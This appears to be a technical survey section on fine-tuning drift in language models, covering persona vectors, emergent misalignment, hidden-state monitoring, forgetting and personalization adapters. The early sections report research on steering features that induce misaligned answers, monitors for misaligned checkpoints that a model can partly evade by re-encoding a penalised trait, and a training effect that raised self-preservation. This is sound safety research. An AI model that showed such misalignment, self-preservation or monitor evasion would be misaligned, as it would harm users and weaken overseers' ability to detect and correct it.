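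Such directions exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they could still steer the finished chat model. Using an SAE trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data, Wang and colleagues similarly found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original model's hidden states produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's hidden states suppressed them. So the harmful data seem to have strengthened a character that the model could already represent.

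Vetter and colleagues looked for such features by comparing each harmful adapter with the sound-advice adapter for the same subject, which cancels the drift caused by the subject. Only 7–27% of SAE features changed under either kind of training, depending on the model and layer. Most of the 200 features that shifted the most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation.

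They then steered the sound-advice models with about 30 promising features per model, and a fifth of these induced misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from harmful training. Random features from the same pool almost never induced misalignment. But across all the models, the size of a feature's shift during training did not correlate with its effect on the output when steered.

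Measuring along a fixed direction can also miss a trait. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait's direction during training, but the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

### Predicting harmful answers from internal drift

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether measuring a model's movement along trait directions can replace repeated tests of its answers. They computed directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the hidden states at the last input token, and measured the drift along each direction.

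Nghiem and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 1,000 examples at a time. For each model, they fitted a statistical predictor on four datasets to estimate the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They tested the predictors on three other datasets, which gave 36 training runs and 468 checkpoints. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous by this definition.

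The monitor's AUROC was 0.989. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 217 dangerous and 251 safe checkpoints form 54,467 such pairs, and the monitor put about 600 of them in the wrong order. The table compares this monitor with others that used different information.

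| Information used | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Length of the average drift | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 0.763 | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the LoRA update | 0.760 | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The length of the drift ranks the checkpoints well, perhaps partly because the test is fairly easy. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 come from the 12 runs that never became dangerous, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. The traits still add information. With seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, the monitor missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints.

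The monitor gives little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before harmful answers passed 6%, 16 at the checkpoint where they did, and four later. It also needs recalibrating for new models. One version trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. After recalibration on that model's runs, it missed 16%.

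Nghiem and colleagues also trained one version of each model on dangerous answers to 1,000 questions about extreme sports, and another on harmless answers to the same questions. After training on dangerous answers, 7.4–26.4% of the outputs were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.46% after training on harmless ones. But training on harmless answers still moved the hidden states along the seven directions, 72% as far as training on dangerous answers did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. Much of the internal drift in these two models therefore occurred with either set of answers, while the content of the answers determined whether the output became harmful.

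The direction of the drift wasn't always informative either. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation between the calibration runs. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction along it as training on bad medical advice. Two Llama runs that gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers moved equally far along this axis and could be distinguished only by the full set of seven numbers.

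### Readable traces on unrelated text

Narrow training also affects hidden states on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each pair of models, they took the difference between the middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over all the texts.

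To interpret the average difference, Minder and colleagues inserted it into a neutral prompt and looked at which tokens the model then predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training data, depending on the type of training and the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, they included "cat" and "kitty". Minder and colleagues also added the average difference to the hidden states while the models answered unrelated requests, which made the answers more like the training data.

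Averaging over many texts makes even a small shared change visible. Suppose training shifts every hidden state by a common vector of length 1, plus a part of length 10 that points in a random direction for each text. Averaged over 10,000 texts, the random parts shrink to a length of about 0.1, while the common vector keeps its length of 1. A trace can therefore be small but clearly readable, though CKA would not detect the common vector at all.

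Minder and colleagues gave the hidden-state results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it could also ask them five questions, but for only 39% without the hidden-state results, even with 50 questions. For these models, the training subject was much easier to identify from the hidden states than from ordinary conversation.

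They explain the traces as overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant signal for baking helps the model predict all of them. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's hidden states that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. Loss on the training data rose in all three models. Loss on web text fell in two of them, so the constant signal had been making those two worse at predicting unrelated text.

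The researchers then tried to remove the traces by mixing web text into the training data, which consisted of 40,000 synthetic documents teaching a set of false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably identify anything more specific than the general subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces fastest, and its learning of the false facts suffered most. Training on fewer documents had a similar drawback.

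General chat training left little or no readable trace, and adapting a model to a professional domain left a weaker trace than narrow training did. A user who writes about many subjects might leave only a faint trace of each, but every example would still share the user's style, so the average difference might reveal the style. Mixing in general text could hide the style but also weaken personalization. The points about users are inferences, since none of the 33 models was trained on one person's writing.

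### Harmless content and small datasets

Training on a harmless style can change hidden states mainly on prompts where the style is relevant. *Personality Vector* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to express particular personality traits. On a personality questionnaire, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' hidden states fell steadily with layer depth. On mathematics problems, the paper found no significant difference between them. This is consistent with Minder and colleagues, because even when the cosine similarity is near 1, there can be a small common shift that is detectable only after averaging.

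Training on harmless content can still have unwanted effects on the output. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. The usual judging method classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. These rates are close to some that other researchers have reported after training on harmful data.

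In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest in size to one user's data. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on 50 examples of one trait at a time, for 24 traits and three models. For the two Qwen models, this took only about seven training steps. Even so, training on some harmless traits increased harmful ones in all three models. Training on cooperation raised the models' tendency to help with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, on a scale that stretches differences near its ends. Training a model to claim to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

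Much of the side effect did not depend on the trait. The average change from training on the other traits predicted the effect of a given adapter with a rank correlation of 0.58. When Hunter and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that expressed no particular trait, its behaviour shifted about half as much as in a typical side effect. The model's average change was in the direction of its own base version, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits, as if almost any further training undid part of its chat training. Similarly, they found that the hidden-state shifts for different traits in an earlier model shared one axis, which accounted for about half of their length.

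Content accounts for less of the change with small, harmless datasets than it does with harmful advice. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. Their example answers also often expressed several traits together, so some of the side effects may come from the examples rather than from how the model generalises.

Hunter et al. and Nghiem et al. both used LoRA, on datasets about the size of the individual histories in Tan et al.'s benchmark. The main difference between these datasets and a user's history is that language models wrote most of the training answers, whereas a user's history is largely human writing.

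Whether a person or a language model wrote the training data may matter a great deal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model derived from them did. Either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing could be responsible. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A user's own harmless writing is therefore unlikely to cause broad misalignment, although no experiment has tested this on personal histories.

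Training on human writing can still change a model's character. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured movement along the "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the usual assistant character from other roles. It ran the tuned models' answers through the original model, so only a change in the text could move the hidden states. After training on human-written advice, the answers had moved away from the assistant character by about half a standard deviation. The answers of a comparison model, Ref-SFT, had moved by only 0.06, but the shift attributed to Ref-SFT's own processing of the text was 0.63, about ten times as large. According to the paper, part of such a shift may come from a change in how the model encodes the axis rather than a change in character.

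## Measuring drift over a sequence of updates

Most of the experiments so far trained a model once, on one set of examples. A model that keeps learning from a user is updated repeatedly, and each update can undo part of what the model learned from earlier ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when later training destroys an ability the model already had. Early work on image classifiers compared forgetting in the output with change inside the network.

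### Forgetting in image classifiers

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five classes of small photographs and then on five other classes. During the second task, CKA stayed high in the layers near the input and dropped sharply in those near the output. To test whether the layers near the output caused the forgetting, the researchers reset some layers to their weights from before the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output recovered more accuracy on the original classes than resetting the same number of layers nearest the input.

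They also found that forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. Training on the new task hardly affects the old outputs if the network represents the new inputs as unlike the old ones, and it does no harm if the tasks are nearly the same.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, repeated the two-task experiment and measured how much information about the first task remained in the hidden states. After the second task, they trained a new linear probe on the first task's images. One network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of probes on its top block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. CKA for that block was 0.22, so the arrangement of the inputs had changed a great deal even though most of the information remained.

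The network did worse than the probe because its old output head no longer suited the new hidden states. In the extreme case, if training only shuffled the order of the numbers in a hidden state, the old head would fail completely, while a new probe would perform as well as before. A deployed model keeps its old head, so its users see the larger drop in performance.

Language models can show a similar gap. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, in which each symbol can expand into several interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. They then continued training on sequences with some of those expansions removed, half of them in the main experiment. The models soon stopped producing the removed expansions. But when one appeared in the input, they still gave it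 almost the same hidden state as its remaining equivalents. This changed only after orders of magnitude more training.

The time until the output changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the hidden states separated was inversely proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore delay the change in output by a factor of 10 and the change in representation by a factor of 100. Luo and colleagues attribute the squared relationship to accumulated noise, since the distance a random walk covers grows with the step size times the square root of the number of steps. They saw a similar delay in a transformer trained on bilingual text and then on one of the languages. Their probe only measures whether equivalent expansions get similar hidden states, so other kinds of drift may have started earlier.

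### One adapter, merged adapters or a memory table

The most detailed record of drift over successive updates comes from Wu's experiment with seven word-inflection tasks, one per language. Given a word's dictionary form and a list of grammatical features, the model had to write the inflected form and nothing else. Wu fine-tuned it on Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, in that order. Training on each task took 125 steps and used each of its 5,000 examples once. The model, from the Qwen family, has 48 layers and 125 billion weights, not counting a separate memory table. Each layer routes each token through ten of 512 small feed-forward networks, called experts.

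Wu ran the sequence three times with the same data. In one run, Wu trained a single rank-16 LoRA adapter on all seven tasks in turn. In another, Wu trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next task. In the third, Wu froze everything except the memory table.

The table is part of the original model and was included in its pretraining. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes it as a way to add capacity with almost no extra computation per token. For example, when the model processes the last token of "the cat sat", it looks up the pair "cat sat" and the triple "the cat sat". Fixed arithmetic rules, called hash functions, turn each sequence into row numbers. There are eight rules for pairs and eight for triples, so the model reads 16 rows of 160 numbers for each token. It scales the retrieved values by a gate that depends on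 the current hidden state, and adds the result to the hidden state at the second layer.

An input's tokens alone determine which rows it uses, so training can't change which rows those are. The table has 320 million rows, far fewer than the number of possible sequences, so two unrelated sequences can share a row by accident. Wu trained only the rows used by the current task's examples, between 51,018 and 149,809 per task. Training on all seven tasks changed a total of 0.21% of the table.

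### Drift on general inputs

The table gives drift from the base model on Wu's 128 mathematics problems, measured at the last prompt token, just before the output head.

| Method | After task 1 | After task 3 | After task 5 | After task 7 | Task 7, if all changes were at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing adapter | 46% | 75% | 67% | 97% | 130% |
| Merged adapters | 45% | 52% | 76% | 64% | 101% |
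| Memory table | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% | 69% |

On the programming problems, the final drift was smaller but in the same order, at 39%, 35% and 15%. The two LoRA runs had almost the same drift after the first task because they had trained identical adapters up to that point. Drift then grew overall in both, though unevenly on the mathematics problems.

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes from the seven rounds. Final drift was below this value for all three methods, so later updates partly undid earlier ones. They did so most for the memory table, where the squared final drift was 15% of the sum, compared with 56% for the continuing adapter and 41% for the merged adapters.

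Although the memory table's curve is flat after the first task, Wu's totals imply that a typical later round still moved the hidden states by about 26% of their original length, while they stayed 21% to 26% away from the base. The base, the previous position and the new position were therefore about equally far apart. Each task seems to have replaced much of the previous task's displacement instead of adding to it.

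Wu concludes that a model that learns indefinitely should store new knowledge only in the table, because drift on general inputs then stays within bounds. Seven rounds are too few to support a claim about indefinite learning, and these tasks probably favoured the table. Navajo and Amharic words contain token sequences that seldom occur in English mathematics, so the model looked up few of the changed rows when it solved the test problems. Training on a user's ordinary English would change the rows for common English word pairs, which the model looks up for almost any English text. Drift on general inputs could then be much larger, but Wu didn't test this.

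The table also learned less, so some of its lower drift may reflect weaker learning. In tests run just after each task, it got a total of 283 of 448 words right, compared with 340 for the continuing adapter and 336 for the merged ones. It also had far less capacity, with about 16 million numbers for each task compared with 2.79 billion trainable weights in each adapter. A fairer comparison would raise the table's learning rate until it learned as much as the adapters and then measure drift.

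### How drift from one layer grows with depth

The memory-table run also bears on a question that Billa's experiments left open, which is whether drift increases towards the output only because the upper layers receive larger updates. In this run, no layer's own weights changed, so all the drift came from the table's contribution at the second layer. It still grew with depth. On the mathematics problems it was 4% at layer 12, 9% at layer 24 and 35% at layer 36. Drift carried up from a lower layer can therefore produce a rising profile on its own. (The figures for layers cover four parallel versions of the hidden state, which the model combines before the head, so they differ somewhat from the figures at the head.)

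With the continuing adapter, drift was already 13% at layer 1 and peaked at 139% at layer 36. It then fell to 100% at the last layer, even though the adapter had also changed the weights of the layers after 36, so those layers must have cancelled part of the drift from earlier layers.

### Drift and mathematical answers

Wu also let each model write its own solutions to the 128 mathematics problems and checked the final answers automatically. Answers the checker could not parse counted as wrong.

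| Model | Drift | Change in NLL | Accuracy | Unparsed answers | Correct among parsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 0 | 55.5% | 56 | 71 of 72 |
| Continuing adapter | 97% | −0.10 | 25.0% | 96 | 32 of 32 |
| Merged adapters | 64% | −0.09 | 73.4% | 33 | 94 of 95 |
| Memory table | 26% | −0.01 | 53.1% | 59 | 68 of 69 |

The continuing adapter lowered the loss (NLL) on the reference solutions more than any other method, but the model lost over half of its accuracy. Both results can hold because Wu measured the loss with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the preceding text of the reference solution. When the model writes its own solution, a change in format near the beginning affects everything after it. Training on thousands of one-word answers might well cause such a change.

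The last column, calculated from Wu's counts, shows that nearly every answer the checker could parse was right in all four models. The differences in accuracy therefore come almost entirely from how many answers could be parsed. Mathematical ability may still have changed, because a model may fail to reach a final answer precisely on the problems it can't solve. Wu says only that format matters at least as much as competence.

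Drift also doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement. The merged adapters moved the hidden states by 64% and raised accuracy by 18 points. On the 64 programming problems, the continuing adapter moved them by 39%, but accuracy rose only from 79.7% to 81.3%. The model solved 8 problems it had failed before and failed 7 it had solved before. With the memory table, it solved 4 more problems and still solved all the ones it had solved before.

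Logit margins help explain the difference between the two subjects. Wu checked the first token of each reference solution. In the base model, the correct token was the top choice in 60 of the 64 programming solutions, and it remained the top choice in all 60 under every method. In mathematics, it was the top choice in only 10 of 128 solutions, probably because a written solution can begin in many ways. It stopped being the top choice in 9 of those 10 with the continuing adapter, all 10 with the merged adapters, and 4 with the memory table.

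### Drift on learned-task inputs

For each learned task, Wu measured drift on 64 test words between the end of that task and the end of the sequence. The table averages the results over the first six tasks, since no task followed the seventh. For general inputs, it averages the mathematics and programming figures.

| Method | Drift on general inputs | Drift on learned-task inputs | Rise in NLL on earlier tasks | Change in accuracy on earlier tasks |
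|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing adapter | 68% | 38% | 0.300 | −11.7 points |
| Merged adapters | 50% | 30% | 0.157 | −7.0 points |
| Memory table | 21% | 39% | 0.305 | −7.3 points |

Drift on general inputs did not predict forgetting. The memory table drifted least on these inputs, but measured by loss, it forgot as much as the continuing adapter and nearly twice as much as the merged ones. Its smaller drop in accuracy is misleading because it started from a lower accuracy. Just after learning Navajo, for instance, it got 6 of 64 words right, compared with 23 for either kind of adapter.

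Drift on learned-task inputs tracked the loss much better. Its rank correlation with the rise in NLL was 0.85 across the 18 combinations of task and method. Part of this correlation could come from differences between the tasks, since the early ones had more training after them, which would increase both drift and forgetting. But when two methods are compared on the same task, the one with more drift also had the larger rise in loss in 14 of the 18 comparisons that can be made from Wu's figures.

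Some relation between drift and change in loss is unsurprising, because with a frozen head the loss on an input can change only if its hidden state changes. Measuring this drift also requires test examples from the earlier task, and with those one can measure the loss directly.

The memory table drifts on these inputs because training on later tasks rewrote rows that earlier tasks also use. Each task shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones, including rows for the fixed wording around every question. By layer 9, drift was 31% on learned-task inputs but 4% on the mathematics problems. The table would probably also drift for a user who starts every request in the same way, although Wu did not train on any user's data.

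Some drift on inputs the model should remember may be harmless. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught a model new facts and measured drift as cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) for things the new facts did not mention. The distance reached about 11% with ordinary supervised training but stayed near 5% with self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier predictions as training targets. The paper attributes the 5% to learning the task's format and found no link between it and forgetting. If vector lengths stay the same, 5% and 11% correspond to relative drifts of about 32% and 47%, so the harmless part is not small.

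### The repeat on Llama-3-8B

Wu ran the same seven tasks on Llama-3-8B, which has no memory table of its own, after adding one filled with zeros so that it initially had no effect on the model. After seven tasks, drift on the mathematics problems was 69% for the continuing adapter, 39% for the merged adapters and 5% for the table. The table's drift was much lower than in Qwen, perhaps because training in Qwen changed rows that the model already used.

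Forgetting again correlated with drift on learned-task inputs, though less strongly (rank correlation 0.71). Macedonian was a clear exception. Its drift was almost the same with the continuing adapter (33.5%) as with the table (32.5%), but its NLL fell by 0.03 with the adapter and rose by 0.38 with the table. The size of the drift can't explain that difference, so the direction of the drift must have mattered.

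The merged adapters also forgot the least in Llama, but they were trained on the full data for each task, while the other two methods used only 1,024 examples per task. This result therefore only weakly supports merging. The comparison between the table and the continuing adapter is fairer because both used the same data.

All the Qwen results come from one seed and one task order. With a different order, the merged adapters' drift might not fall after the fifth task, and the continuing adapter's drift might not jump at the end. The memory table's low drift on general inputs is the most reliable finding, because the gap was large and appeared in both models.

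### Choosing which memory slots to change

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues had already tried to avoid interference by training only selected parts of a memory. In their 1.3-billion-weight model, a pool of a million memory slots replaced one of the 22 feed-forward networks. Unlike Qwen's table, this memory selects slots by comparing the hidden state with each slot's learned key. For every token, each of four lookup heads retrieves the 32 best matches.

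The method trains the slots that the new material uses heavily and other text seldom uses. A slot's score is its share of all lookups in the current batch, multiplied by

log((B + 1) / (n + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 such batches, a slot that appears in 9 of them has its share multiplied by 4.6. A slot that appears in all 1,000 gets a score of zero, however often the new material uses it. The formula comes from search engines, which use it to find the words that are distinctive of a document.

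Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, training only the 500 highest-scoring memory slots at each step. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. The methods used different optimizers, whichever worked best for each, but the memory method also forgot less when they all used the same one.

Training every slot that the new facts used caused more forgetting, and so did choosing slots by frequency alone. So having each input read only a small part of a memory isn't enough to prevent interference. In Wu's experiment, the same scoring rule could have frozen the rows for the fixed wording around the questions, if the sample of ordinary text contained that wording. It is unknown whether this would have reduced the table's forgetting.

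*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models pretrained without them and also found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. Lin and colleagues measured only outputs, so it is unclear whether their method also reduced internal drift.

### Monitoring three small models by their outputs

Paula and colleagues ran their three-stage experiment on three models with about a billion weights or fewer. The adapter had rank 8, and each model saw each stage's 500 examples once, so a stage took about 32 training steps. The table gives the KL divergence on the reference set and the accuracy averaged over the three tasks after each stage. The base accuracies are derived from the gains the paper reports for each task.

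| Model | Measure | Base | After central-bank statements | After science questions | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | KL | 0 | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |
| | Accuracy | 40% | 52% | 44% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | KL | 0 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |
| | Accuracy | 38% | 52% | 61% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | KL | 0 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |
| | Accuracy | 43% | 54% | 58% | 49% |

Gemma ended below its starting accuracy. The paper says Llama did too, but this is true only for arithmetic. Llama's average over the three tasks was still 6 points above its base. The same adapter settings and 1,500 examples improved two models and made Gemma less accurate.

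Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic. Llama's score, for example, fell from 44% to 24%. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have stopped working through the steps. This could also explain the jump in KL, which Paula and colleagues computed for the first token after the prompt. If a model has learned to begin its answers with a digit, its predictions for that token will differ greatly from the base model's, even if it could still answer most requests well.

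They also tracked how far the most likely token led the second most likely. In Llama, this lead was about the same at the end as in the base model, although the predictions had changed enough for the KL divergence to reach 3.8.

When Paula and colleagues trained the tasks in reverse order, arithmetic again caused the largest rise in KL, and Gemma again ended furthest from its base. Over the 18 checkpoints from both orders, higher KL went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). The correlation was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29, and not significant, in the reverse order. Some of the correlation probably reflects the difference between Gemma and the other two models, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. They therefore recommend KL for monitoring but not yet as a trigger for stopping or reversing an update.

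Their paper sometimes calls the KL divergence "internal drift", but they calculated it from next-token probabilities and did not record hidden states. It is therefore unknown whether Gemma's internal representations also changed more than those of the other models. Recording hidden states at the same checkpoints would have taken little extra work, because the protocol already runs the base and tuned models on identical inputs.

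## Adapters trained on individual users' histories

Most research with real users' histories tests whether personalization improves a model's answers. The usual benchmark is LaMP, by Salemi and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues used to test their private adapters. Each user's history in LaMP pairs inputs with the outputs that person chose or wrote, and the model has to predict the user's output for a new input.

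Sui and colleagues reran this method, called OPPU, on six LaMP tasks with Llama-2-7B and averaged each score over three runs. In the table, "pooled" is the model tuned only on other users, and "retrieval" adds items from the user's history to that model's prompt. LINEUP, Sui and colleagues' own method, trains only eight numbers per user.

| Task and score | Untuned | Pooled | Retrieval | Private adapter | LINEUP |
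|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 3.2% | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories, accuracy | 35.5% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings, average error (lower is better) | 1.342 | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines, word overlap | 0.137 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 0.156 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Tweets, word overlap | 0.131 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

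Pooled tuning accounts for most of the private adapter's gain over the untuned model on every task. Some of that gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Random guessing among the 15 film tags would get about 6.7% right, so the untuned model, which scores 3.2%, must often fail to give a valid tag. Retrieval changes no weights for the individual user, but it beats the private adapter on news categories and nearly matches it on tweets.

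### How much of a private adapter is shared

Sui and colleagues then looked inside the OPPU adapters for four of the tasks. Each adapter changes 64 weight matrices. For each matrix, they found the 32 output directions that best summarise the adapters of one group of users, and measured how much of another user's adapter lies in those directions. If D is the change to the matrix and the columns of Q are the shared directions, the coverage is

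‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Here ‖D‖² is the sum of the squared entries of D, which they call the update's energy. An update with strength 3 in one shared direction and strength 4 at right angles to all the shared directions has an energy of 25 and a coverage of 9/25, or 36%.

A set of 32 random directions would cover 32/4,096 of the energy, or 0.78%. For a stricter control, Sui and colleagues pooled the users' training examples, assigned them at random to made-up users with histories of the same sizes, and trained an adapter for each made-up user. The table shows how much of a real user's update each set of 32 directions covers.

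| Task | From other real users | From made-up users | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54.1% | 37.7% | 0.78% |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% | 0.78% |
| Paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% | 0.78% |
| Tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% | 0.78% |

Between two thirds and four fifths of the coverage remains when the directions come from random mixtures that reflect no real person, so most of the shared structure probably comes from the task, the base model and the training procedure. The other 14 to 21 points come from something real users have in common and random mixtures lack. It might be consistency, for example, since a real user may favour the same few tags throughout.

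Private training also does more than continue the changes made in the pooled stage. Only 2.0% to 3.7% of a user's update lies in the output directions of the pooled adapter, and removing those directions changes the coverage by less than a point.

That leaves 32% to 46% of the energy outside the shared directions. This remainder may include noise from training as well as what is specific to each user. To tell them apart, one could train two adapters on the same user with different random seeds and check how much of the remainder they share. Sui and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect the choice of users, not variation between training runs.

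All these percentages describe weights. They can't be read as shares of internal drift, because how far an update moves the hidden states also depends on the inputs.

### One adapter, different effects on different requests

How much each part of an adapter helps varies from request to request, even though the adapter itself stays the same. On film tags and news categories, Sui and colleagues took the first eight shared directions in each matrix and calculated how the loss on each request would change if the adapter's component along each direction were slightly stronger. They then ranked the directions from most to least helpful for each request.

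Two requests from the same user gave somewhat similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.145 for film tags and 0.400 for news. For requests from different users, the correlations were 0.008 and 0.059. Even after differences in overall sensitivity were removed, variation between one user's own requests made up 82.7% of the total variation for film tags and 61.3% for news. When directions were deleted outright to check the calculation, the changes in loss matched the predictions almost perfectly, though this check covered only two users per task.

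A fixed change to the weights can help with one film and hurt with the next. We should expect this from the margin identity, because the direction that matters in the final hidden state depends on which token is correct. The identity may also explain some of the agreement within users. A journalist who writes mostly about politics will keep needing the same label, which would make the rankings similar whatever the journalist's style.

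Sui and colleagues also tested hidden states directly while controlling for labels. Using the pooled model without any private adapter, they calculated which vector, added to the hidden states at a given layer, would most reduce the loss on items in a user's history. They then removed the directions associated with the 15 labels and checked whether the remaining vector would also reduce the loss on that user's new requests. On average it did, on both tasks, while vectors from other people's histories gave no reliable benefit. This is good evidence that a history contains a personal signal beyond a preference for certain labels. However, the test finds a change in hidden states that would help, and does not measure the drift that training an adapter causes.

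### What the eight numbers do

LINEUP uses a bank of 32 small adapters that Sui and colleagues trained jointly on many users. The new user's history determines which adapters are candidates, and the current request determines how to weight the four that the model uses. A further correction to the hidden states depends on eight numbers. These are the only values trained for the new user, compared with 4.19 million in a private adapter.

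LINEUP scored higher than the private adapters on all six tasks, but the eight numbers account for less than half of its advantage on film tagging. With the correction switched off, so that no values are trained for the user, LINEUP tagged 63.4% of films correctly, compared with 61.9% for the private adapter. Estimating the eight numbers from the history raised this to 63.9%, and training them raised it to 64.5%. Replacing the candidates chosen from the history with random ones lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 49.7%.

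The personal information is therefore mostly in the history, which LINEUP uses to choose the adapters. Sui and colleagues put the storage at 16 bytes per user, which is eight numbers at two bytes each, so it leaves out the history or any summary of it. Their result doesn't show that eight numbers can describe a person, but it does show that, on these tasks, a model doesn't need millions of private weights if it has a good set of shared changes to choose from.

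### Personal information in hidden states

In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how adding personal information to the prompt changes hidden states. They ran each user's requests with and without the most relevant personal information and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each request. For each user and layer, they averaged the hidden states in each condition and subtracted one average from the other to get a single vector.

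These vectors lie mostly in a few directions. For tweets, 3 dimensions out of 4,096 accounted for 80% of the variance, 32 for 90% and 177 for 95%. Nearly all users shifted the same way along the first dimension, while their shifts along the others were spread around zero. Liu and colleagues call these the collective shift and the personalized shifts.

Part of the collective shift may come from adding any user's text to the prompt, rather than from personalization. The added text makes the prompt longer and gives the model examples to follow, which could move the hidden states in a similar way for every user. Adding a different user's text to the same requests would show how much of the shift is due to this. The collective shift also makes the vectors look simple, though the differences between people may be more complex. The first dimension's average is far from zero, so the calculation evidently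 did not subtract the collective shift first, which can account for most of the variance in a single dimension when it is large. The slow climb from 80% to 95% suggests that individual differences take up many more dimensions.

Liu and colleagues then trained such shifts directly. Their method, PerFit, leaves the weights alone and replaces a hidden state h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R projects h onto a few coordinates, Wh + b gives their new values, and Rᵀ maps the difference back to the space of h. PerFit first trains one shift on all users' data, then a second for each user. On average, it trains 92.3% fewer parameters than OPPU. It did better on film tags (63.0% against 60.0%) but slightly worse on tweets. Changing a few directions is therefore enough to personalize these outputs, although an ordinary adapter may still cause drift in many more.

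Small gaps between these methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. OPPU's accuracy on film tags was 60.0% in Liu and colleagues' runs and 61.9% in Sui and colleagues', a larger difference than LINEUP's 1.3-point lead over PerFit on the same task.

### Updating as the user changes

LaMP treats a user's history as one fixed set. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) instead divides real histories into five consecutive periods, using 100 researchers for an abstract-writing task and 100 Amazon customers for a review-writing task. The users' writing changed over time. For abstracts, the difference in meaning between the first and last periods was 7.1 times the random variation within a user's history, and for reviews it was 4.1 times.

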